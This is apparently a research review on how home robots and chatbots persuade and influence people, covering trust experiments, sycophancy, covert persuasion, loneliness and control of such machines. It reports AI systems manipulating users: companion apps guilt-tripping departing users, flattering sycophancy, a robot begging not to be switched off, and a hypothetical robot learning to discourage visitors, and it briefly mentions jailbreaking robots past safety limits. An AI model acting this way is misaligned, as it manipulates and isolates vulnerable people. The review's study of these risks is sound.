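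In a different setting, seeming human helped a robot win trust with a promise. *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* describes a game in which people decided whether to trust a partner. The partner was a computer in a box with lights, a female humanoid robot or a woman who resembled the robot. In half the cases, the partner first sent a message with a promise. A promise from the robot increased trust only among people who thought the robot was very like a human, and a promise from the box had no effect.

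The two findings are compatible if people consider what the speaker stands to gain. A salesclerk obviously wants a sale, so a more humanlike clerk attracts more of the suspicion people have of salesmen. The care robot's owner doesn't think of it as a salesclerk, since it spends most of the day fetching her glasses and reminding her to take her tablets. Its body might therefore make its promises more credible without arousing suspicion, at least until she learns that the manufacturer earns money from the plan. Neither experiment tested a robot that was both a helper and a seller.

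### Obedience and pity

The best-known demonstrations of robots' influence are older, and their robots followed simple scripts. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit. All 26 people followed it, including those who had just seen it lose its way. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

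This apparent obedience is weak evidence that a body adds influence, because the experiment didn't test whether people would follow the same directions from an illuminated sign just as faithfully. Participants may also have assumed that a university wouldn't send them into a real fire. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes another study whose participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. A household robot wouldn't benefit from that enthusiasm, but its owner might trust it because they trust the hospital that recommended it.

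*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer et al., 2018) tested social pressure from robots and from people. Participants compared the lengths of lines, an easy task, after three small robots had all given the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers right when they were alone and 75% with the robots present, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched what the robots had said. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. This partly answers Burtell and Woodside's question about whether anyone would conform to a machine, at least for machines that give no reasons for their answers. Current models can give reasons, and a robot that argued for its wrong answer might have more influence on adults.

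Pity for a robot influenced some adults in a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues. After participants finished a session with a Nao robot, the experimenter told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on. The other 30 took roughly twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot hadn't objected. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and others said they didn't want to act against its will.

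These people lost nothing and disobeyed no instruction by leaving the robot on, so the plea only had to overcome a mild preference. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot begging from a screen for comparison. But the method would be easy to use in a home. A manufacturer could have a companion robot look at its owner and plead with her whenever she tried to cancel her subscription.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

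*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on a robot's manner. It was a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory, where they talked face to face with Pepper. Half met an *expressive robot*, which made eye contact, gestured as it spoke, nodded, and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. With the other half, Pepper followed the same script but stayed motionless and gave none of these signals.

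Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes three sessions for each man, each beginning with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel, food or superpowers. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island, chose the most useful of three items and heard the robot argue for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change his ranking. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. They also asked about his trust in the robot, recorded activity at the front of his brain with a forehead sensor, and took saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone people usually associate with affection.

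In the first two sessions the robot behaved sensibly. In the third it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical reasons, interrupted the men, and asked them to repeat themselves. Its influence over their choices fell by more than half. Trust and influence both fell whether the robot was expressive or motionless.

Some of that fall in influence would probably have happened with any adviser whose arguments got worse. A man could ignore an illogical argument for taking a mirror to a desert island without losing trust in the robot. The faulty session also came last for everyone in the main experiment, when the men may have been tired of being contradicted. Topoglu and colleagues checked this by varying the order and found small effects in the same direction.

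The expressive robot's mistakes did produce a distinctive rise in activity in two brain areas, one that helps to detect broken expectations and another that people use to work out what others intend. In exploratory analyses, the more closely the two areas worked together, the higher the man's oxytocin level. Higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust, which was in turn associated with less influence. This chain of associations appeared only with the expressive robot. The researchers suggest that oxytocin was a sign of wariness here, and that people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as bad manners and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

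The evidence that a robot's mistakes damage trust is stronger than the evidence that charm makes the damage worse, which is the popular version of this result. The claim about charm rests on a chain of correlations that the researchers found by exploring the data, with only about 25 men in each group. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to stand out from chance. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), an article by four of the same researchers, also notes that all the participants were young men and that the study used only one robot design. The researchers would like to test whether a robot can regain trust by apologising.

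The researchers describe the benefit of expressiveness as deeper engagement, but people can be more engaged by a robot without taking more of its advice. The clearest practical lesson is that a robot has to be reliable before it can be persuasive. That is an obstacle for the robots of late 2026, because a talking robot with poor hearing or timing interrupts people and asks them to repeat themselves. It is less of an obstacle in the longer run, since better speech recognition would remove those faults, and the models that beat the debaters usually had a plausible reason for what they were arguing.

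### A hand on the arm

Robots can touch people, which could give them a kind of influence that chatbots lack. In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, adults around the world watched scenes between two people or between a person and a robot. One character said "I am sad", the other touched their arm to comfort them, and the first character returned the touch. The viewers rated how trustworthy the characters were and how appropriate and pleasant the touch seemed. Trust made them view the touch more favourably, and their judgements depended partly on how readily they trusted others in general. The researchers also found limits to how far these ideas apply to companion robots.

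The viewers only watched, so the experiment did not measure how a robot's touch feels. In an older study, *Touched by a robot* (Chen and colleagues, 2011), a robotic nurse wiped the forearms of 56 people. It told some of them that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. The movement was the same, but people responded more favourably when they thought the robot was cleaning.

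This suggests that people accept a robot's touch more easily when it has a practical purpose. A care robot would often have one, such as steadying its owner on the stairs or helping her into a cardigan. She might trust it more after such help, and that trust might extend to its advice about the monitoring plan. But neither study measured whether touch changed a decision, and a robot that grips too hard could lose her trust just as quickly.

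### What a face adds to an argument

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI beat the debaters, warn that their results may not apply to spoken or face-to-face conversation, where rapport might matter more. But they also cite two large experiments with human speakers as reasons not to expect a face to add much persuasive power.

In the first study, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans a selection from 72 short clips, 48 of them political advertisements and the rest popular videos about Covid-19. For each clip, a person watched the video, read a detailed transcript that described the important images, or saw nothing. Compared with the transcript, video increased people's belief that the events had really happened by 0.26 standard deviations for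 the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid-19 clips. Its advantage in changing opinions was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11. The largest persuasive advantage for any clip was smaller than the smallest advantage in believability.

In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, explained the difference with a stain remover advertisement. A viewer can believe the stain came out of the shirt and still not want to buy the product. Similarly, a care robot that showed its owner footage of a fall might convince her that the fall had happened without convincing her to buy the plan.

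The transcripts didn't change opinions much either, which makes the result less reassuring. For the advertisements, reading the transcript moved people by 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, and video added another 0.08, so the video had about twice the effect of the text. It matters a great deal whether a face adds a fixed amount to a message's effect or multiplies it. In the debating experiments, the AI's text moved people by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If opinions had a standard deviation of 28 points (an assumed figure), a fixed bonus of 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations would add two or three points, while doubling the effect would add 13.

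A fixed bonus seems more likely. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a transcript is a dull way to present an argument, and that a well-written article might have come closer to the video. A leading AI model already writes well, so video would add less to its influence. However, nobody in these experiments could reply to the speaker on screen.

The second experiment did involve conversation. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), 1,485 Americans each talked by video with a trained canvasser for about ten minutes about unauthorised immigration. The experiment randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and, separately, whether they listened attentively and without judgement or made less effort to listen. The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Good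 listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the issue, but the story worked equally well without it.

An expressive robot's nods and eye contact are meant, in large part, to convey attentive listening. If attentive listening doesn't make a trained canvasser more persuasive, there is little reason to expect a robot's imitation of it to change many minds. The imitation could still affect whether the owner wants to talk to the robot again, which a study of a single conversation can't measure.

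When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its messages in the debating experiments, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it became about four points less persuasive. Seeming more human didn't make up for supplying less information. In the charity experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional fundraisers, although it had no face or voice.

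Assertiveness may add more to an agent's persuasiveness than expressiveness does. *Never say never* reports an online study in which people read or judged scenarios where an agent encouraged someone to do physiotherapy. How assertive the agent seemed strongly affected how persuasive they thought it was, while its expressiveness had only a small effect. The researchers suspect that expressiveness would matter more in a physical robot, which can use its voice and movements. The raters were judging whether the agent would persuade someone else, which people may not be good at predicting.

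A body might add most to an AI's influence by getting people's attention. Rand notes that video could catch people's attention in a news feed even if it is no more persuasive once they are watching. Similarly, a robot that walks into the room and says good morning is harder to overlook than a phone notification. Since reach can matter more than persuasive skill, this could give the robot far more influence than a two-point gain from having a face. The passers-by who ignored the robot in the phone study show that this advantage has limits, but they could walk away more easily than someone who lives with a care robot.

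### Talking instead of typing

A body could also make the machine communicate more slowly, since a robot that talks to its owner has to go at the speed of speech. This matters because the AI lost its lead when it had to write at the debaters' typing speed, about 34 words a minute.

Suppose a robot and its owner talk for 14 minutes, the length of a typical conversation in the experiments, and the robot speaks for half of that time. At 150 words a minute, an assumed but ordinary rate, it says

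$$150 \times 7 = 1{,}050 \text{ words}$$

The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in an average conversation, about seven times the 280 or so that a coached debater typed. In a seven-minute spoken conversation, the AI and a human adviser would each say about 1,050 words. The AI would lose its lead because speech would cut its word count by nearly half, while people talk much faster than they type.

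Its lead in factual claims might not shrink as much. The unrestricted AI made about one claim every 52 words. Under a length limit, it wrote more concisely and made about one every 29. The coached debaters made roughly one every 60. The typed figures in the table come from the experiments, some of them rounded. The spoken figures apply those rates to speech and are only illustrative.

| Persuader | Words in 14 minutes | Factual claims |
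|---|---|---|
| Coached debater, typing | 280 | 5 |
| AI, typing without limits | 1,900 | 37 |
| Human adviser, speaking | 1,050 | 17 |
| Robot, speaking as loosely as the unrestricted AI wrote | 1,050 | 20 |
| Robot, speaking as concisely as the restricted AI wrote | 1,050 | 36 |

A concise robot could make about as many claims aloud as the AI did at full speed in text, and twice as many as a person. Listeners probably couldn't follow them all. Thirty-six claims in seven minutes is about one every 12 seconds, and a listener can't skim the dull parts or go back to check a number. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of objections. Rapid speech could have the same effect, or it could lead an elderly listener to ask the robot to stop.

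A real conversation with a human adviser would also differ from the table. Debaters who no longer have to type might use the time for stories or pleasantries instead of facts, and an experienced debater can speak much faster than 150 words a minute. Speech probably narrows the AI's lead over people, but nobody has measured by how much. A manufacturer could also avoid the limit by having the robot display text as well as speak. Pepper has a tablet on its chest, and a care robot could talk for a minute and then show its owner three pages of figures, or send them to her daughter.

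### One AI in four forms

Researchers do not seem to have published the most direct test, which would give one AI a single goal, such as persuading people to take out a monitoring plan, and compare its success as text, as a voice, as a face on a screen and as a robot in the room. The nearest comparison is a vocabulary study described in *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario*, in which learners remembered significantly more words when taught by a physical robot than by an on-screen character or a voice alone. The study tested memory rather than persuasion, though people who remember more of an argument might also be more likely to act on it.

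The AI would need the same model and instructions in every version. A fifth version, in which the text appears no faster than speech, would separate the effect of speed from the effect of the voice. Each comparison would then isolate one change:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Fast text and text at speaking speed | The amount of information |
| Text at speaking speed and a voice | Tone, and hearing instead of reading |
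| A voice and a face on a screen | Expression and gaze |
| A face on a screen and a robot | Being in the room |

The main difficulty is size. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

An experiment with two groups of 25, like the Pepper experiment, can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.79 standard deviations, which is seven to ten times the advantage that video had over text in changing opinions. Experiments of that size can show whether people follow a robot out of a smoke-filled corridor, but they would nearly always miss a two-point change in opinion. This may be one reason the reviews disagree.

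To detect a difference of 0.1, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group. If the researchers also measured opinions beforehand, and these correlated at 0.8 with the later measurements, about 560 per group would be enough. At half an hour each, one robot could talk to 560 people in seven working weeks. That is a lot of work for a robotics laboratory, but the text experiments were much larger, with thousands of people.

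The researchers should also vary whether the robot is present when people decide. Half of the participants in the robot group would sign or refuse with it in front of them, and the other half would decide alone after it had left. If the robot got more people to sign than the screen did only while it was present, its body would be adding social pressure, and a rule that lets customers cancel within two weeks would undo much of the harm. If just as many people signed after it had left, they would have come to believe what it told them, and a chance to cancel would protect them much less.

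## Do the effects last and build up over months?

A care robot that fails to sell its owner a monitoring plan can try again the next day. If it talks to its owner ten times a day, they will have more than 3,600 conversations in a year. Most persuasion experiments consist of a single conversation of a few minutes with a stranger. The effects of a robot's small successes could add up over the year, or each could fade before the next.

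So far, chatbots' effects on opinions seem to fade fairly quickly, and eight weeks of hidden political argument shifted people's views by about 1 percentage point. The evidence is somewhat better that regular use changes habits, such as whether people ask one another for help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of chatbots and covers weeks rather than years.

### How quickly a changed opinion fades

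Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o about British politics, and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In separate research on Americans, about a third remained after a month, according to David Rand in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The chatbots in that research had moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. If a third of that shift lasted, it was little more than one point.

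These figures help to estimate the ceiling on a robot's influence, which depends on how much of each shift a person loses before the next conversation. Suppose 39% of a shift survives for 30 days and the rest fades at a steady rate. The daily loss is then

$$\lambda = 1 - 0.39^{1/30} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3%. A robot that nudged its owner by a tenth of a point every day would eventually move her by $0.1/0.031 \approx 3.2$ points, and would be nine-tenths of the way there after about ten weeks. Continuing for another five years would add almost nothing.

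But a steady rate of decay is too simple. At 3% a day, only about 1% of a shift would remain after five months, yet about 15% of the effect of the AI that beat the champion debaters remained after five to ten months. Part of a changed opinion seems to fade quickly while a small remainder lasts. Those remainders could build up past the ceiling if each conversation gave the owner something new to think about. A robot might find that difficult, since the number of arguments for a night-time monitoring plan is limited.

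### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of slow, covert influence. In this field experiment, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

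Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Assuming the groups were about equal in size and earlier opinions correlated at 0.8 with later ones, the margin of error on each effect would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The true effect of the hidden argument could then be zero or more than twice the estimate, but it would still be far smaller than that of the open conversation.

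One likely reason for the gap is that chatbots have few opportunities to discuss politics. People mostly ask them for practical help and information, and a request for a recipe doesn't naturally lead to a discussion of economic policy. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy.

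Secrecy may also limit what a chatbot can say. It can slip a remark into an answer about mortgage rates, but a page of evidence against the user's opinion would reveal that it is trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Instructing the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply. A chatbot that hides its aim may therefore gain little from secrecy and lose the facts that account for most of its effect.

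Fading explains less of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. But even if only 39% of its 21-point effect had lasted a month, about 8 points would remain.

By the same arithmetic, more time would probably not have increased the effect much. If the hidden chatbot had nudged people equally every day, a total of 1 point after eight weeks would mean about 0.04 of a point a day, and the total would level off at about 1.2 points. This assumes that the effects of hidden nudges fade as fast as those of openly persuasive conversations, which nobody has tested.

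The result applies less well to the care robot's sales pitch. An economic policy rarely comes up in conversation, but an old woman and her care robot will often talk about falls and bad nights. The robot can also raise the subject itself, while a chatbot usually waits for its user to type something. And the woman may have no settled opinion about the monitoring plan that the robot would have to change.

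*聊天机器人正悄然左右人类选择* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, gives an imagined example of how natural such a pitch could sound. A user tells a chatbot that he has been sleeping badly. It reassures him that this is common when a relationship is under strain, mentions a new sleeping drug that would cost him $15 after insurance, and offers to book an online consultation for two o'clock the next day, when his calendar is free. The eight-week experiment measured opinions about a policy, so it gives little idea of how many people would accept the appointment.

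Some doubt that the effects seen in experiments occur much outside them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuaders, there should be signs of their use, and he finds none. This is a fair challenge to predictions of sudden swings in opinion, but a weaker one to predictions of small effects, because a covert 1-point shift would be almost impossible to detect in an election result, even if it decided the election.

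### Loneliness after weeks of use

Using a chatbot may change people's habits even when it doesn't change their opinions. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that those who used it more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. People who already trusted the chatbot and who easily became attached to other people felt lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. These effects were less severe when ChatGPT spoke aloud, particularly in a neutral tone, which is mildly reassuring about talking robots.

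The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone lonely. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or talked and what sort of conversations they had, but participants decided how much time to spend using ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. A companion study by OpenAI analysed more than 40 million interactions and found that emotional conversations made up a large share of use only for a small group of heavy users.

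A Canadian trial did include comparison groups. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with the AI did no more for loneliness than journaling, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

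Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suspects the chatbot fell short because it didn't let students care for someone else. The fact that people wrote the robot's replies in the Tokyo trial therefore seems more important. But students have plenty of chances to meet people, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly.

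The students did not seem dependent on Sam either. After the study, they were less likely to keep talking to it than participants with human partners were to keep texting those partners.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from people who already use it gives a better idea of what long use has done to them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked the assistants on their computers. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so this was not a study of people with virtual partners.

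Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for the whole period than among those who gave it up for a day. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the period. Neither their general well-being nor their working time changed significantly.

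Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Only 7.7% of participants' written answers mentioned this directly, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Still, a useful machine could plausibly make someone lonelier by replacing the help they would otherwise seek from other people, even if it never acts as a friend. For example, an old woman who can't change a light bulb might ask her neighbour, who may stay for a cup of tea. If her robot changes the bulb, they lose that chance to talk without noticing it.

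The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made an effort to see people instead. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. It also reports that Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. The result of 0.10 could therefore easily be too high or too low.

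Loneliness fell more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the time they spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. People who signed up early may also differ from latecomers in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that such effects build up.

The result is consistent with the trials in which robots made lonely old people somewhat less lonely. Those participants lived alone, and the robot mostly filled time they would have spent without company. The ChatGPT users had people they could ask for help, and the AI seems to have replaced some of that contact. A robot could have both effects on the same owner, keeping her company on evenings when she would otherwise be alone but also giving her neighbours fewer reasons to call.

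### When the user says goodbye

A company that profits from users' attachment can also try to increase it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells from users. More than a third of the replies used one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something interesting he would miss.

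They then reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased engagement with the chatbot after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The starting point was low, because people usually type very little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

The tactics also had drawbacks for the seller. People felt more manipulated, said they were more likely to stop using the app, and were more inclined to criticise it to others. These reactions were strongest when the messages were needy or coercive. But quitting and criticising were only stated intentions, and people often keep subscriptions they mean to cancel.

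Losing subscribers might matter more to a company than the extra minutes gained from clingy goodbyes. In an invented example, 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average customer stays for $1/0.05 = 20$ months. If clingy goodbyes raise cancellations to 6%, the average falls to about 17 months, and the company loses a sixth of its subscription income however long each conversation lasts. For a company that sells advertising by the minute, the extra minutes might roughly offset the lost customers, so the harm to a company would depend partly on how it makes money.

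Owners would find it harder to give up a robot than an app. Someone can delete an app in seconds, but a woman who relies on her robot to bring her medication may put up with a lot of sulking. The robot could also sound hurt whenever she put on her coat or picked up the telephone, the equivalent of saying goodbye to an app, and this could gradually discourage her from going out or calling people. Nobody has tested this with a robot, so the size of the effect is a guess.

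### A machine that knows what its owner wants to hear

Months of shared history could also make a robot too easy to persuade. An AI's tendency to agree with its user when it shouldn't, called *sycophancy*, probably comes from training that rewards answers people like. A memory of the user helps the system predict which answers that user will like.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested this on nine language models. Each model answered the same prompts with and without a short description of an invented user, including details such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared the answers. In the table, 50% would mean the description made no difference.

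| Situation | Answer with the description was more emotionally supportive | Answer with the description went along more with the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | 66% | 27% |
| Judging a dispute in which the user was at fault | 64% | 51% |
| Debating an opinion | Not measured | 70% |

When the models acted as advisers, personal details made them kinder but also more willing to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, where the models acted more like the user's peers, such details made them more open to the user's opinion. Kelley and Riedl think that models follow the role the conversation suggests, and that personal details strengthen that role. A care robot would have to be both an adviser and a companion, so its behaviour might depend on which role it had taken on.

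They also had one model, Qwen3, argue against a copy of itself for ten rounds. A description of the opponent did not make the model significantly more likely to abandon its position, but it gave in more often when the opponent cited supposed personal experiences. In a similar test about goals, these personal appeals made the model more likely to support what the user wanted at the moment over what she had said she wanted in the long run.

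Suppose the care robot's owner wants to keep walking without a frame, and her robot suggests a walk around the garden. "I don't feel like it" is easier to counter than an explanation that her hip kept her awake until four and that she spent a week in bed after last going out in the cold. A robot that remembers that week would have even more reason to give way, and sometimes it should, because these are good reasons to stay indoors. Kelley and Riedl's test doesn't distinguish a model that recognises a good reason from one that yields to any personal story. Their users were also invented, so the test doesn't show what effect months of real memory would have.

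An audit of real accounts found a much smaller effect, at least in politics. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports preliminary results from 167 Americans whose own ChatGPT accounts answered the same election questions with memory on and off. Memory changed the answers by more than they normally vary, but the lean towards the user's own party was only 0.08 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. Companies have stronger reasons to keep a chatbot neutral about elections than about a quarrel between sisters.

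Excessive agreement seems to be a particular problem in personal disputes. Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, a Ukrainian article about a New York Times investigation, says that Anthropic found excessive agreement in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes described users' partners as manipulative or narcissistic after hearing one side of the story. If someone lives alone with a robot and complains to it about her daughter, a response like that could do more harm than any opinion the robot gives on taxes.

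Customers may not want companies to fix the problem. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. An ordinary commercial chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

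Engineers can reduce sycophancy. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed excessively in relationship conversations half as often as the previous version, according to Главком. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

It is less clear that constant agreement would make an owner's opinions more extreme. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but that conversations meant to strengthen those beliefs showed no sign of doing so. Agreement may matter more in private quarrels. Kelley and Riedl cite research in which sycophantic AI left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. A robot that repeatedly took its owner's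 side could therefore prolong a quarrel.

### Robots that stayed for months

Loss of interest has been a problem in most of the few long studies of robots in ordinary homes. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for about six months and reported in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017) why people stopped using them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and useful for them to keep using it.

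Those robots could do and say far less than current models can, so boredom may be less of an obstacle now. A robot that remembers last week's conversation and has something new to say about it should stay interesting for longer. But nobody has properly tested whether usefulness would keep people using a robot for a year, because late-2026 robots are not yet useful enough around the house.

The finding that opinions fade seems the most likely of the chatbot results to hold for a robot, because it depends more on the owner's memory and other conversations than on what the machine looks like. Neighbours would probably also do fewer small favours for each other, and the loss might be greater with a robot, which can do the physical jobs that a chatbot leaves to other people. The failure of covert argument over eight weeks is a weaker guide to what a robot would achieve, since it would have more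 chances to speak and could choose when to do so.

We don't yet know whether growing fond of a robot makes its owner easier to persuade. The experiments on loneliness didn't test whether people took the robot's advice, and the persuasion experiments mostly used machines that people had just met. An owner's affection might make her trust the robot's advice about the monitoring plan, or she might be fond of it and still learn to ignore its advice.

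If a user depends on the robot's practical help, the manufacturer could have power over her even if the robot never persuades her of anything. After three years of the robot doing her shopping and changing her light bulbs, she may have nobody else she is used to asking, so she might keep paying even if the company doubled the monthly fee.

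## Who would control such machines, and what could restrain them?

Parties other than the manufacturer might also set a home robot's goal. An advertiser could pay to influence its recommendations, a government could demand access to it, and an intruder could take it over. The AI might also come to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. As of December 2026, the law only partly addresses each of these risks. The European Union bans manipulation by AI, including in homes, only when significant harm is likely, and it allows emotion recognition there. "Sponsored" labels made little difference in a large experiment on selling by chatbots.

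### Sellers and advertisers

A manufacturer has the easiest access, because it writes the robot's instructions and can change them overnight with a software update. If it sells subscriptions, it also has a reason to make the robot discourage cancellations. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government allegations that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Amazon had only web pages to work with, whereas a robot in the kitchen could hear its owner tell her sister that she meant to cancel, and raise the subject that evening when she was tired.

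A manufacturer that refused to do this might lose business to one that didn't. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) similarly argues that a minimum legal safety standard would let companies design companion chatbots safely without losing to their competitors.

The closest precedent for a third party paying to influence a machine's advice involves doctors. Practice Fusion, an American maker of medical records software, took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to show doctors alerts that encouraged them to prescribe opioids. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle the case. The alerts looked like neutral medical advice to the doctors. A care robot that recommended a brand of painkiller would look just as neutral to its owner, and it could wait to recommend the brand until it detected that she was in pain.

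Advertisers are already interested in selling through conversation. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, warns in *Persuasion Pipeline* that AI can now create personalised advertising and continuously become more persuasive, on a scale earlier systems could not reach. A robot would add its owner's reactions to the data available for those improvements.

### Governments, intruders and the AI itself

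Perlo and colleagues warn that people inside governments or companies could use robots' data to track someone's movements around the clock, and use what they learned to silence dissent. Police have already asked for recordings from home devices. In an Arkansas murder investigation, Amazon resisted handing over recordings from a suspect's Echo speaker until the suspect agreed to release them in 2017. Unlike that speaker, which stayed in one place and had no camera, a care robot would have a record of who visited, what they talked about and how its owner reacted.

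A government could also choose the robot's goals, often for good reasons. Local governments in South Korea have given Hyodol companion robots to old people who live alone, partly to remind them to take their medicines. The same robots could deliver political messages. Perlo and colleagues imagine a laundry-folding robot that runs on a Chinese company's model and gradually misleads its American owners. The experiment with eight weeks of hidden argument suggests that this would change few opinions, so surveillance seems the more serious danger.

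In 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in homes in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. The owners knew at once that something was wrong, but a fraudster would have good reason to listen silently for a few weeks before acting.

An intruder may not need to break into the software either, because a visitor who knew what to say to the robot could try to misuse it. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people used carefully chosen instructions to get AI-controlled robots past their safety limits, a technique called *jailbreaking*. Commercial robots have also disclosed confidential information in response to simple prompts.

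A robot could develop an aim that nobody chose. The best precedent is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become far too flattering and agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A robot could go wrong in a similar way if its training rewarded long conversations. Its owner would probably talk to it most on days when nobody visited her, so the robot might learn to discourage visitors. Access to her reactions would make such failures more likely, because training could use her smiles as ratings.

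### Selling books by chatbot

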